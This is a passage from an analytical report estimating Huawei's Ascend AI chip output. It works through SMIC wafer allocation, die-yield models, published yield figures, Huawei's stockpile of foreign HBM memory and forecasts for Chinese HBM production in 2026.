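### The share that goes to Ascend

Huawei's phones are probably the biggest competitor for these wafers. Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030, Huawei's latest phone processor at the time, at about 140 mm², roughly a fifth of the size of a 910B die. About 400 fit on a wafer, and 240 of them would work at a yield of 60 percent, the middle of the range CSIS gives for SMIC's phone processors. The same wafer would produce only 24 good Ascend dies at a yield of 30 percent.

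On these assumptions, making 10 million phone processors a year takes about 3,500 wafers a month, as many as making a million Ascend dies. Epoch AI says Huawei ships tens of millions of phones a year. Making processors for 30 million of them would take about 10,400 wafers a month, which is about half of the 20,000 in CSIS's estimate, or almost a quarter of 45,000.

Huawei's Kirin phone chips and Ascend chips also compete for capacity on SMIC's newest process. Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) cites TechInsights' finding that the Kirin 9030 uses an evolved version of SMIC's technology, which Ahmad and Wagner identify as N+3. Huawei needs the same process for the Ascend 950.

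Other AI chip designers also want SMIC's wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, say SMIC's limited capacity constrains China's efforts to replace Nvidia more immediately than chip design does. Triolo reports that by late 2025 SMIC had agreed to make limited quantities of chips for Biren, MetaX, Enflame, Moore Threads and Sophgo, and he expected it to make more for such companies in 2026. US controls prevent these companies from using TSMC.

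These companies probably took far fewer wafers than phones did in 2025. Even if each of Cambricon's roughly 128,000 chips that year contained two dies as large as Huawei's, SMIC could have made them with about 900 wafers a month at a 30 percent yield, before packaging losses.

*America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that by November 2025 the Chinese government was also trying to steer SMIC's output toward Huawei. Triolo says that SMIC gave in to pressure to devote most of its advanced capacity to Huawei. CSIS's sources also said that Huawei had more leverage over SMIC than any other customer did, enough to restrict its Chinese competitors' share.

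With priority at SMIC, Huawei could receive most of the advanced wafers and still use only a small part of them for Ascend, because it also needs wafers for phone processors and for Kunpeng, its line of server processors.

Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Ascend got a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity. They expected the share to rise, partly because they think TSMC makes Huawei's server processors and networking chips, which leaves more of SMIC's wafers for AI chips. Their baseline of 20,000 wafers a month is a scenario, not an allocation SMIC has agreed to.

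### Factories linked to Huawei

The Financial Times reported that one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and that two more would follow in 2026. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates these factories. They estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

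That much spending suggests Huawei is serious about making its own chips, but there is little evidence of output so far. Triolo describes two Huawei facilities in Shenzhen and one in Dongguan. He expected them to struggle into 2026 to reach commercial yields even at 14 nm, before they moved on to 7 nm, and he is skeptical of the Financial Times's schedule. Nikkei's reporting in KrASIA also describes early-stage factories. One Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, runs development and pilot lines. Another, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, was founded only in late 2023 and aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

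In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei still outsourced all its high-volume chip production to SMIC. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry. The Huawei-linked factories therefore probably contributed almost nothing to Ascend output in 2024 and 2025, so estimates for those years can treat SMIC as the only Chinese source of dies.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may add some capacity sooner. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction, and one of Nikkei's sources said Huawei had given Hua Hong technical help. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. domain-b's *China's No. 2 chipmaker prepares 7nm process as Beijing pushes semiconductor self-reliance* reports that Biren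 is among the companies considering the new lines. If such customers leave SMIC, Huawei could get some of their wafers there.

### What each allocation would produce

The table shows how many good Ascend dies SMIC would make in a year at different wafer allocations. It assumes a fixed yield of 30 percent, midway between the 20 and 40 percent that different sources reported for early 2025. It also assumes 80 dies per wafer, so each wafer provides 24 good dies.

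| Wafers a month for Ascend | Share of 20,000 | Share of 45,000 | Good dies a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 5% | 2% | 288,000 |
| 2,500 | 13% | 6% | 720,000 |
| 5,000 | 25% | 11% | 1.44 million |
| 10,000 | 50% | 22% | 2.88 million |
| 20,000 | 100% | 44% | 5.76 million |

Patel and colleagues state that a single-digit share of SMIC's capacity is enough for more than a million dies. Under these assumptions, making a million dies a year at a 30 percent yield would take about 3,500 wafers a month, or 7.7 percent of 45,000. The statement is therefore correct for a share of 8 or 9 percent, but a 5 percent share would give only about 650,000 dies. At a 20 percent yield, a million dies would take almost 12 percent of SMIC's capacity. If that capacity were 20,000 wafers a month, they would take 17 percent at a 30 percent yield.

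The forecast of "millions of Ascend die per month" from 20,000 wafers a month makes sense only as a year's output, because the wafers can't hold that many dies. At a 30 percent yield, they would provide 480,000 good dies a month.

Triolo's account contains a similar confusion between monthly and annual wafer counts. He cites a calculation by the analyst TP Huang that 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each would make 3 million AI chips a year, and treats this as an upper bound for Huawei and smaller designers combined. The arithmetic works if 100,000 is the annual number of wafers, but Triolo has just given it as China's possible monthly capacity by the end of 2026. A year at that rate would produce 36 million good dies.

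The same method shows why capacity figures alone cannot settle the dispute over SMIC's output in 2025. If SMIC's capacity rose steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month over the year, the average was about 32,500. The table below compares this with a constant 20,000, which would fit Nikkei's report. The first row gives the number of dies needed for 200,000 910Cs, allowing for packaging losses. The others give the two readings of SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC.

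| Good dies from SMIC in 2025 | Wafers a month needed | Share of 32,500 | Share of 20,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 533,000 | 1,900 | 6% | 9% |
| 1.5 million | 5,200 | 16% | 26% |
| 2.5 million | 8,700 | 27% | 43% |

With an average of 32,500 wafers a month, all three forecasts are possible. SMIC could have made 2.5 million Ascend dies and still had almost 24,000 wafers a month for phones and other customers. With only 20,000, it would have had about 11,300 left after making the same number of dies, barely enough for 30 million phone processors. If Nikkei's figure is right, the highest forecast is hard to believe, but 1.5 million dies would still have been possible.

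These calculations apply only to the 910B and 910C. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² each. More of these smaller dies fit on a wafer, and each is less likely to contain a defect. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to get reasonable yields and large volumes. SMIC could therefore supply more 950s than 910Cs from the same number of wafers, even if each N+3 wafer takes longer to make.

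## What share of SMIC's dies work

The number of working Ascend dies depends as much on SMIC's yield as on the number of wafers it produces. SMIC does not publish its yields, and estimates from analysts and the press range from 20 to 50 percent. Much of that range is probably due to sources counting different things. Die size also provides a rough check on which estimates are plausible.

### How many dies fit on a wafer

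Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so some silicon at the edge goes to waste. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

**dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)**

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies that would hang over the edge. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,690 mm², so for Huawei's 665.6 mm² die the first term is 106.2. The second is 942.5 ÷ 36.5, or 25.8. That leaves about 80 dies, which matches the CSIS estimate.

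Real wafers hold slightly fewer dies, because factories need narrow lanes between the dies to saw them apart and cannot use the wafer's outer edge. With lanes of 0.1 mm and an unusable edge 3 mm wide, the formula gives about 76. Estimates of yield differ by a factor of two, so this 5 percent difference matters little.

### Why large dies fail more often

A speck of dust or a badly printed line can ruin a die. If such defects land at random, and a single one is enough to make a die useless, the yield is:

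**Y = exp(−A × D)**

D is the average number of defects per unit area. Suppose a factory has 0.2 defects per cm². Huawei's die covers 6.66 cm², so it would have 1.33 defects on average, and about 26 percent of the dies would have none. A die half as large would have a yield of 51 percent.

TSMC's yields at 7 nm fit this model well. CSIS puts the defect-free yield at about 41.5 percent for Nvidia's 826 mm² A100 in 2020, and at over 90 percent for Apple's A12 phone processor, which measures about 83 mm². With 0.107 defects per cm², the model gives 41 percent for the A100 and 91 percent for the A12. It gives 49 percent for Huawei's die, so even TSMC would have made only about half of these dies without a defect.

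However, this formula underestimates the yield of most real wafers, because defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a faulty machine can ruin several neighboring dies and leave the rest of the wafer clean, so the same average number of defects ruins fewer dies. Engineers often allow for this with the formula Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With 0.2 defects per cm² and an α of 2, Huawei's die would have a yield of 36 percent instead of 26 percent.

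Designers also build in spare circuits. Nvidia can switch off a defective part of a finished chip by blowing tiny electrical fuses, according to CSIS. A defect therefore usually reduces performance or uses up a spare circuit, rather than ruining the whole chip. Nearly all designers of advanced chips plan for defects similarly. CSET says low yields may also explain the 910B's reduced core count.

Yield also depends on which dies count as good, because Huawei can sell dies with a few dead cores as lesser models. Suppose that the Ascend die has 25 cores, the most that CSET found active in any 910B, and that they fill half of its area. If 20 percent of dies have no defects, the simple model would give a yield of 36 percent when buyers accept at most one dead core and 45 percent when they accept at most five, counting only dies with no other damage.

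### The published figures

In mid-2024, Asia Financial reported a 20 percent yield for 910Bs with SMIC dies, citing TrendForce. By then, SMIC had been producing the chip for more than half a year.

That November, Potkin reported in Reuters' *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025* that the yield was around 20 percent for the 910C and only around 50 percent for the 910B. The 910C figure came from one person briefed on the results. Potkin's sources said the 910B's yield had forced Huawei to cut production targets and fill orders late. ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 910Bs that year but had received fewer than 30,000 by July. This shows Huawei was short of chips, but it doesn't confirm that low yield was the cause, because a lack of wafers would have caused the same delays.

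The best-known high figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips was "close to 40 per cent", up from 20 percent about a year earlier. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, and Wccftech quotes the passage. According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), the improvement had made the Ascend production line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60 percent, the industry standard for similar chips. MERICS gives the same figures, which probably come from the Financial Times story.

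CSIS disputed the story within weeks. Its industry sources said that the newspaper was wrong and that the yield was still 20 percent.

Two banks later gave estimates in between. Mizuho estimated in May 2025 that the 910C's yield was about 30 percent, according to TechNode. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield on AI chips to be 30 percent at the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relies on an excerpt from the bank's report posted on social media. The bank also expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month that year, mainly for Ascend. At yields of 20 to 30 percent, those wafers would provide 1.3 to 2 million good dies, a range that includes the 1.5 million in the lower reading of the SemiAnalysis forecast.

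Newer figures are scarce. Hart (2026) puts the 910C's yield at 20 to 40 percent in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, an article on the website Auton AI News. Hart names no source, and the range matches that of the 2025 figures, so it may not reflect new information.

Hart also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast from August 2026 that SMIC's yield will reach 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2035. If the bank means dies as large as Huawei's, a 50 percent yield would require about 0.104 defects per cm², roughly matching TSMC's early 7 nm results from 2020.

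| Source | Date | Yield | What the source says it describes |
|---|---|---:|---|
| TrendForce, reported by Asia Financial | Mid-2024 | 20% | 910Bs made by SMIC |
| Potkin | November 2024 | About 20% | 910C |
| Potkin | November 2024 | About 50% | 910B |
| Financial Times, reported by TrendForce | February 2025 | Nearly 40% | Huawei's latest AI chips |
| CSIS | March 2025 | About 20% | Fully functional 910B dies |
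| Mizuho, reported by TechNode | May 2025 | About 30% | 910C |
| Morgan Stanley, reported by Wccftech | Forecast for end of 2025 | 30% | AI chips made by SMIC |
| Hart | September 2026 | 20–40% | 910C |

Some of these sources hold SMIC to too strict a standard for dies of this size. Potkin writes that advanced chips need yields above 70 percent to be commercially viable, and Hart contrasts SMIC's yields with the more than 90 percent that leading foundries get on mature processes. By the simple model, a 70 percent yield on Huawei's die would require half the defect density TSMC had in 2020, and a 90 percent yield would require about a seventh. Nvidia made large profits on a chip with a defect-free yield of 41.5 percent, because it could also sell chips with some defects.

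### Perfect dies, usable dies and finished chips

CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources may have counted dies that work with reduced performance as well as fully functional ones. The example with 25 cores shows that this could account for the whole gap. If 20 percent of the dies are perfect, also counting those with a few dead cores could easily raise the yield to 40 percent.

This explains the level of the newspaper's figure better than its rise. The newspaper's sources also said the yield had been 20 percent a year earlier. Unless they had changed what they counted, SMIC's yield by their measure had doubled, even if the share of fully functional dies was still only 20 percent.

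CSIS counts a die as fully functional if it has no defects or only defects that don't reduce its performance, such as the loss of a spare circuit. CSIS says Huawei's customers, unlike Nvidia's, have shown little demand for dies that fall short of this. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to how many chips Huawei could sell at full price. But Huawei was short of chips, and buyers who could not get the best model may have accepted a lesser one.

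Partly working dies might also explain why Potkin's sources gave such different yields for the 910B and 910C, which use the same logic die. A die with several dead cores can still be used in a 910B, but if the 910C needs nearly perfect dies, fewer will qualify. In the example, 45 percent of the dies could be used in some model of 910B and 20 percent could be used in a chip that needs all 25 cores, close to the 50 and 20 percent in the Reuters report.

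Potkin's sources may instead have been describing finished chips. If half of all dies worked and 40 percent of 910C packages survived assembly, Huawei would get 20 percent of the 910Cs it would have if every die and package worked. That assembly rate is low compared with the 75 percent that CSIS reported a few months later, but Huawei was only sending out samples of the 910C in November 2024. However, Potkin's source blamed SMIC's lack of advanced lithography machines, which affects the dies and not the packaging.

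The Financial Times's 40 percent figure is more likely to describe dies than finished 910Cs. The newspaper reported that Huawei made no 910Cs in 2024, so the earlier yield of 20 percent can't have been for finished 910Cs. If the 40 percent were for finished 910Cs, and 75 percent survived assembly, the die yield would have to be about 53 percent. By the simple model, SMIC would then have had fewer defects than TSMC had in 2020, which is implausible because SMIC's factory was short of inspection equipment.

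In *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, Tsai and Li apply the 40 percent figure to the 910C by name, as many later articles do. Readers who take it for a yield of finished chips won't subtract packaging losses, as they would from a die yield. At 40 percent, 80 dies provide 32 good ones, enough for 16 910Cs before packaging losses and 12 after.

### Who gains from a high or low figure

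Huawei benefits from a high yield figure because it reassures customers waiting for chips. The Financial Times story also matched what the company was telling the government. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had told Xi Jinping a week earlier that recent breakthroughs had eased his concerns about China's lack of advanced chip production. A high yield figure also helps Nvidia argue for selling to China.

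A low yield estimate suits defenders of the export controls. It may also help SMIC justify the premium of up to 50 percent that Potkin reports it charges for chips made with its advanced processes.

CSIS supports the controls, and it warned in its report that Huawei could have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. A yield of 40 percent would have strengthened that warning, so the fact that CSIS reported 20 percent is a modest reason to trust its figure. The figure still depends on unnamed sources, as the newspaper's does.

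The estimate of 20 percent for early 2025 and Morgan Stanley's 30 percent for the end of the year could also both be right if SMIC's yield rose in between. CSIS says a shortage of inspection and measurement tools had kept SMIC from improving its yield, and the equipment SMIC bought in early 2025 may have eased that shortage.

### A check against phone processors

SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor on N+2, the same process as its dies for the 910B and 910C. If defect density is the same for both products, the yield of the small phone die implies a yield for the large Ascend die.

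To illustrate the effect of die size, Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for this 137 mm² processor. Solving 0.70 = exp(−1.37 × D) gives a defect density, D, of about 0.26 per cm². Epoch AI applies this density to an 800 mm² die and gets a yield of 12 percent. For the 665.6 mm² Ascend die, the same calculation gives about 18 percent, or 14 good dies per wafer. That yield is close to the 20 percent that CSIS reported.

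The result depends heavily on the assumed 70 percent yield, which is the top of CSIS's 50 to 70 percent range for SMIC's phone chips. The table shows how the result changes with that assumption.

| Yield of the 137 mm² phone die | Defects per cm² | Implied yield of the Ascend die | Good Ascend dies per wafer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.51 | 3% | 3 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 8% | 7 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 18% | 14 |
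| 80% | 0.16 | 34% | 27 |

If SMIC's phone yield were 60 percent, the simple model would put the Ascend yield at 8 percent, far below every published figure. Defect clustering would narrow the gap. With an α of 2, a phone yield of 70 percent implies an Ascend yield of 26 percent instead of 18. Some phone dies may also fail because they run too slowly or use too much power, and such failures don't necessarily become more common as dies get larger. In that case, SMIC would have fewer defects than its phone yield suggests, and more of its Ascend dies would work than the model predicts.

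In the simple model, a 40 percent yield on the Ascend die would correspond to about 83 percent on the phone die, well above the CSIS range. This suggests that only about 20 to 30 percent of Ascend dies work fully. The share that Huawei could use in some product, including partly defective dies, could still be 40 percent.

### Why the Ascend 950 uses smaller dies

Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose dies of only about 400 mm² for the Ascend 950 because of yield. Huawei could use TSMC's dies for many of its 910Cs, but Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC.

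At 0.26 defects per cm², about 35 percent of 400 mm² dies work, twice the share for the older die. A wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies, compared with 80 of the older ones, so the number of good dies per wafer rises from about 14 to about 50. Both chips use two logic dies, so a wafer could supply seven Ascend 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s, before packaging losses.

Huawei gains less from the smaller die if SMIC's process has fewer defects. If 30 percent of 910C dies work, the same defect density gives a yield of 48 percent for the smaller die. The number of good dies per wafer then rises from 24 to about 70, slightly less than threefold.

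The newer process accounts for only part of the reduction in size. Ahmad and Wagner measured the basic circuit cells on N+3 as about 18 percent smaller than on N+2. If everything on the 910B's die shrank by that much, the die would still measure about 545 mm². Huawei may have moved some functions to other dies. Epoch AI describes a purported image of one version of the 950 in which the two compute dies sit between what appear to be separate input/output dies. Those dies also have to work, though SMIC could perhaps make them on an older process with fewer defects.

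N+3 may also have a higher defect density than N+2. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 needs much more repeated patterning than TSMC's comparable N6 process and is less mature. Its transistor fins are also taller and narrower, about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6. Narrow fins break more easily and vary more in shape, which can lower yields. Hart writes that TechInsights has reported significant yield problems on N+3, but gives no number.

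The smaller die leaves Huawei a lot of room for a higher defect density. If N+3 had 50 percent more defects per cm² than the 0.26 implied by Epoch AI's assumption, a wafer would still provide about 30 good dies for the 950. With twice as many defects, it would provide 18. The defect density would have to be about 2.2 times as high for a wafer to supply as few 950s as 910Cs.

### Good 910C dies per wafer

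For most of 2025, a yield of 20 to 30 percent seems most likely for fully functional 910C dies. A yield of 40 percent is plausible if Huawei could use many of the partly working dies. The only support for 50 percent is Potkin's figure for the 910B, which may include partly working dies. It may also describe something other than SMIC's output, since every 910B in the known teardowns contained TSMC dies.

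The table assumes 80 dies per wafer. The 910C figures do not account for packaging losses, and the last column gives the defect density that the simple model implies.

| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | 910Cs those dies could supply | Good dies a year from 1,000 wafers a month | Defects per cm² |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 16 | 8 | 192,000 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 24 | 12 | 288,000 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 32 | 16 | 384,000 | 0.14 |
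| 50% | 40 | 20 | 480,000 | 0.10 |

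## How many chips memory and packaging allow

At a die yield of 30 percent, one SMIC wafer provides enough logic dies for 12 Ascend 910Cs. To finish those chips, Huawei also needs 96 HBM stacks and enough packaging capacity. Chinese companies made very little HBM in 2025, so nearly all the stacks were foreign-made, and Huawei could not easily replace them.

The 910B and 910C both need four memory stacks per logic die. If TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, as Patel and colleagues believe, Huawei needed 11.6 million stacks to use them all. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that Huawei had about 10.4 million, enough for 2.6 million dies. On those figures, Huawei would have run out of memory before it ran out of TSMC dies, and any dies SMIC made would have added to the surplus of dies. If TSMC supplied only 2 million dies, there would have been enough memory for another 600,000 from SMIC.

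Huawei has designed one version of its 2026 chip around slower, cheaper memory, but Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for training leading language models with modern methods or for running them on a large scale.

### The stockpile of foreign memory

Patel and colleagues believe China acquired 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung and the rest from other suppliers or by indirect routes. Samsung supplied 7 million in December 2024, after the US announced its controls but before the deadline for full compliance. It had memory to sell because it had failed to win much business from Western AI chipmakers.

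The analysts' figure of 1.6 million 910Cs is 13 million memory stacks divided by eight per chip, which does not account for packaging losses. If 75 to 80 percent of packages survived assembly, the same stacks would yield 1.2 to 1.3 million chips.

No other organization seems to have published an independent count. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* puts the stockpile at about 11.7 million stacks but also cites SemiAnalysis. Tsai and Li report that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024, though some analysts put the share lower. That makes large shipments plausible but doesn't confirm the number of stacks.

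Accounts also differ on who owned the memory. The Korea Times (2025) attributed all 13 million stacks to Huawei, while Patel and colleagues wrote in September that "China" had procured them. Other Chinese companies were buying memory too. The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM*, from August 2024, quotes a source who said that the buyers ranged from satellite manufacturers to technology companies such as Tencent, and that it was difficult to estimate how much they had bought.

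The Samsung and SK Hynix memory that TechInsights found in 910Cs was HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said that it "continues to strictly comply" with export rules, according to GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’*. Both replies are consistent with the SemiAnalysis account that Samsung sold to Chinese customers that passed the memory on to Huawei.

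Huawei could not legally restock HBM after the controls took effect. The controls cover stacks that can move more than 2 GB per second per square millimeter of area, and the Commerce Department said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM and Semiconductor Equipment to China*. This is broader than the rule Patel and colleagues describe, which covers anything more advanced than HBM2E and would have left the 910C's memory unrestricted. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* adds that the government also restricted less advanced HBM for certain buyers and uses.

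### How much memory was left for 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of what remained of the stockpile works out as follows:

- **Huawei's memory:** 80 percent of 13 million stacks is 10.4 million.
- **Memory in finished chips:** 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each contain about 6.1 million.
- **Memory used:** at an 80 percent packaging yield, Huawei would have used about 7.6 million stacks to finish those chips.
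- **Memory left:** the remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 more 910C packages, of which 280,000 would work.

The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. If Huawei got 60 percent instead of 80, it would have had 7.8 million stacks, with only 200,000 left after 2025, enough for 20,000 more 910Cs. The table also shows the effect of a lower packaging yield.

| Huawei's share of the 13 million stacks | 910Cs left at 70 percent packaging yield | At 75 percent | At 80 percent |
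|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | Short by 78,000 | Short by 29,000 | 20,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 215,000 | 280,000 |
| 100% | 378,000 | 459,000 | 540,000 |

"Short" means that Huawei could not have made all the chips that Epoch AI subtracts without other memory. So if the estimate of about 800,000 chips in 2025 is right, and most of them were 910Cs, Huawei probably received at least 60 percent of the stockpile. Epoch AI has no direct evidence for the 80 percent figure. It uses the same percentage for smuggled memory, and explains there that this is roughly Huawei's share of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce.

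It is also unclear when the count of 13 million begins. Epoch AI assumes that China built up these stacks in the last few months of 2024, so it subtracts only chips made from late 2024 onward. But Patel and colleagues give no starting date for their total. If it includes stacks that Samsung delivered earlier in 2024, Huawei may have already used some of them in 910Bs made that year.

Packaging losses could account for most of the remaining memory stacks. Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025 total about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. At an 80 percent packaging yield, those chips would have used 9.5 million of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks, leaving 900,000 for 2026, enough for 90,000 910Cs.

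Starting the count earlier also fits SemiAnalysis's expectation that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. The chips that Patel and colleagues estimate for 2024 and 2025 contain about 8.1 million stacks. With packaging losses of 20 to 25 percent, Huawei would have used 10.1 to 10.7 million stacks, or about four-fifths of the 13 million. China would have run out if other Chinese companies used the rest. The firm's numbers are therefore consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong.

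Whether memory limited output in 2025 depends on how many stacks Huawei had left at the end of the year. If packaging takes two months and Huawei was finishing about 54,000 910Cs a month, roughly a million stacks would have been in unfinished packages at any time. If only 900,000 stacks were left, nearly all of them would have been in those packages, and memory would clearly have been the limit. If 2.8 million were left, Huawei could have finished more chips and something else must have held it back, although it may have been saving some memory for 2026, knowing that it would be hard to replace.

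### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM provided enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025. Using it could have let Huawei save stockpiled memory for later, so Epoch AI adds these chips to the 280,000 from the stockpile, for a total of 430,000 910Cs in 2026. It also estimates that there is enough smuggled memory in 2026 for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version of the 950 that uses HBM.

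At an 80 percent packaging yield, 150,000 910Cs need 24 million GB of memory, equal to 1.5 million 16 GB stacks, or a little over a tenth of the stockpile. The 80,000 950DTs, with 96 GB each, need less than half as much in total.

Epoch AI calls these estimates "highly uncertain and speculative." It inferred the volume of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors, assuming that all the extra revenue came from selling this memory at $15 per GB. The extra revenue may have had other causes. The assumed price may also be too low, since people familiar with the market told Reuters in October 2026 that HBM from unofficial channels could cost several times the normal price. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would account for half as much memory, enough for 75,000 910Cs in 2025.

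Epoch AI assigns the 2025 supply of smuggled stacks to the 910C and assumes that the stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E. The known 910C samples contain the older HBM2E, and it is unclear whether Huawei could use newer stacks in the same chip. If it could not, the 150,000 should not be added to the 910C total. Smuggling may also have declined, since Patel and colleagues believe that the trade they traced through the two distributors had stopped by September 2025, though they could not rule out other sources.

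### Forecasts of Chinese HBM for 2026

Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running down, so its later output depends on Chinese memory makers, mainly CXMT. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 2 million would be enough for 250,000 chips, while 300,000 chips would take 2.4 million. Neither figure allows for packaging losses. At an 80 percent packaging yield, 2 million stacks would make 200,000 910Cs.

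3DTested gives a slightly higher version of the SemiAnalysis forecast, with 2.2 million stacks and 250,000 to 400,000 910Cs. The top of that range is too high, because 400,000 910Cs would need 3.2 million stacks.

The Substrate's forecast is far higher, at 7 million stacks and about 590,000 chips. If these are 910Cs, 7 million stacks would be enough for 875,000 before any losses, so the forecast must assume that about a third of the stacks fail in packaging or go to other companies.

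Epoch AI instead starts with the wafers that CXMT allocates to HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that this allocation would grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026, but treats 30,000 as the rate at the end of 2026, not the average for the year. It also applies its five-month lag between wafer and finished chip. Together, these two adjustments reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

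A simplified example shows why the effect is so large. Suppose CXMT's allocation rises steadily from zero at the start of 2025 to 5,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, then to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Chips finished in 2026 would use the roughly 106,000 wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. Multiplying the end-of-2026 monthly rate by 12 would give 360,000.

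Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller company that Epoch expects to make a tenth as much as CXMT. That would be enough memory for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. Each uses four stacks of 24 GB, so Huawei would need about 1.2 million stacks at an 80 percent packaging yield. For Huawei's assumed share to reach that number, CXMT and XMC together would have to make about 1.6 million stacks.

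| Forecast for 2026 | Chinese HBM stacks | Chips |
|---|---:|---|
| Epoch AI | About 1.6 million (implied) | 240,000 950DTs |
| Patel and colleagues | About 2 million | 250,000–300,000 910Cs |
| 3DTested | About 2.2 million | 250,000–400,000 910Cs |
| The Substrate | 7 million | About 590,000 |

The chip totals are not directly comparable because a 950DT uses half as many memory stacks as a 910C. The 2 million stacks in SemiAnalysis's forecast could supply 500,000 950DTs before packaging losses, if the stacks were the right type. The forecasts are also not independent, since Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates and 3DTested repeats SemiAnalysis's forecast.

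### What CXMT had produced by late 2026

CXMT fell behind its schedule for HBM3. By October 2025, it had reportedly delivered samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026, according to DigiTimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. By January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* had reported delays, which TrendForce attributed to technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not yet placed orders for mass production.

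The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that CXMT had also begun making small quantities of the next generation, HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, a trial stage before a manufacturer has fully proven its process, and suggests mass production could follow in 2027.

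The most detailed account is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), from October 28. Two people familiar with the matter said only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one source expected limited production to begin within two months. In testing, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E.

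Yields are low partly because a stack combines many dies, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If all the losses came from adding layers, and each layer had the same chance of working, the yield would be:

**stack yield = (yield per layer)^(number of layers)**

A stack of eight memory dies has a yield of 25 percent if each layer works about 84 percent of the time, and 70 percent if each layer works nearly 96 percent of the time. At 84 percent per layer, only one in eight 12-layer stacks would work. This helps explain why Epoch AI expects CXMT to mass-produce eight-layer stacks before 12-layer ones.

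CXMT's lack of EUV lithography machines is probably a smaller problem for now. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* points out that the American memory maker Micron used repeated patterning to make several generations of advanced memory without EUV. CXMT could do the same, although it will eventually need EUV for finer designs. It also has enough ordinary memory wafers. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, the 30,000 wafers a month for HBM would be less than 9 percent of CXMT's capacity in 2026. But the company still has to install the equipment to turn those wafers into HBM and learn to stack the dies reliably.

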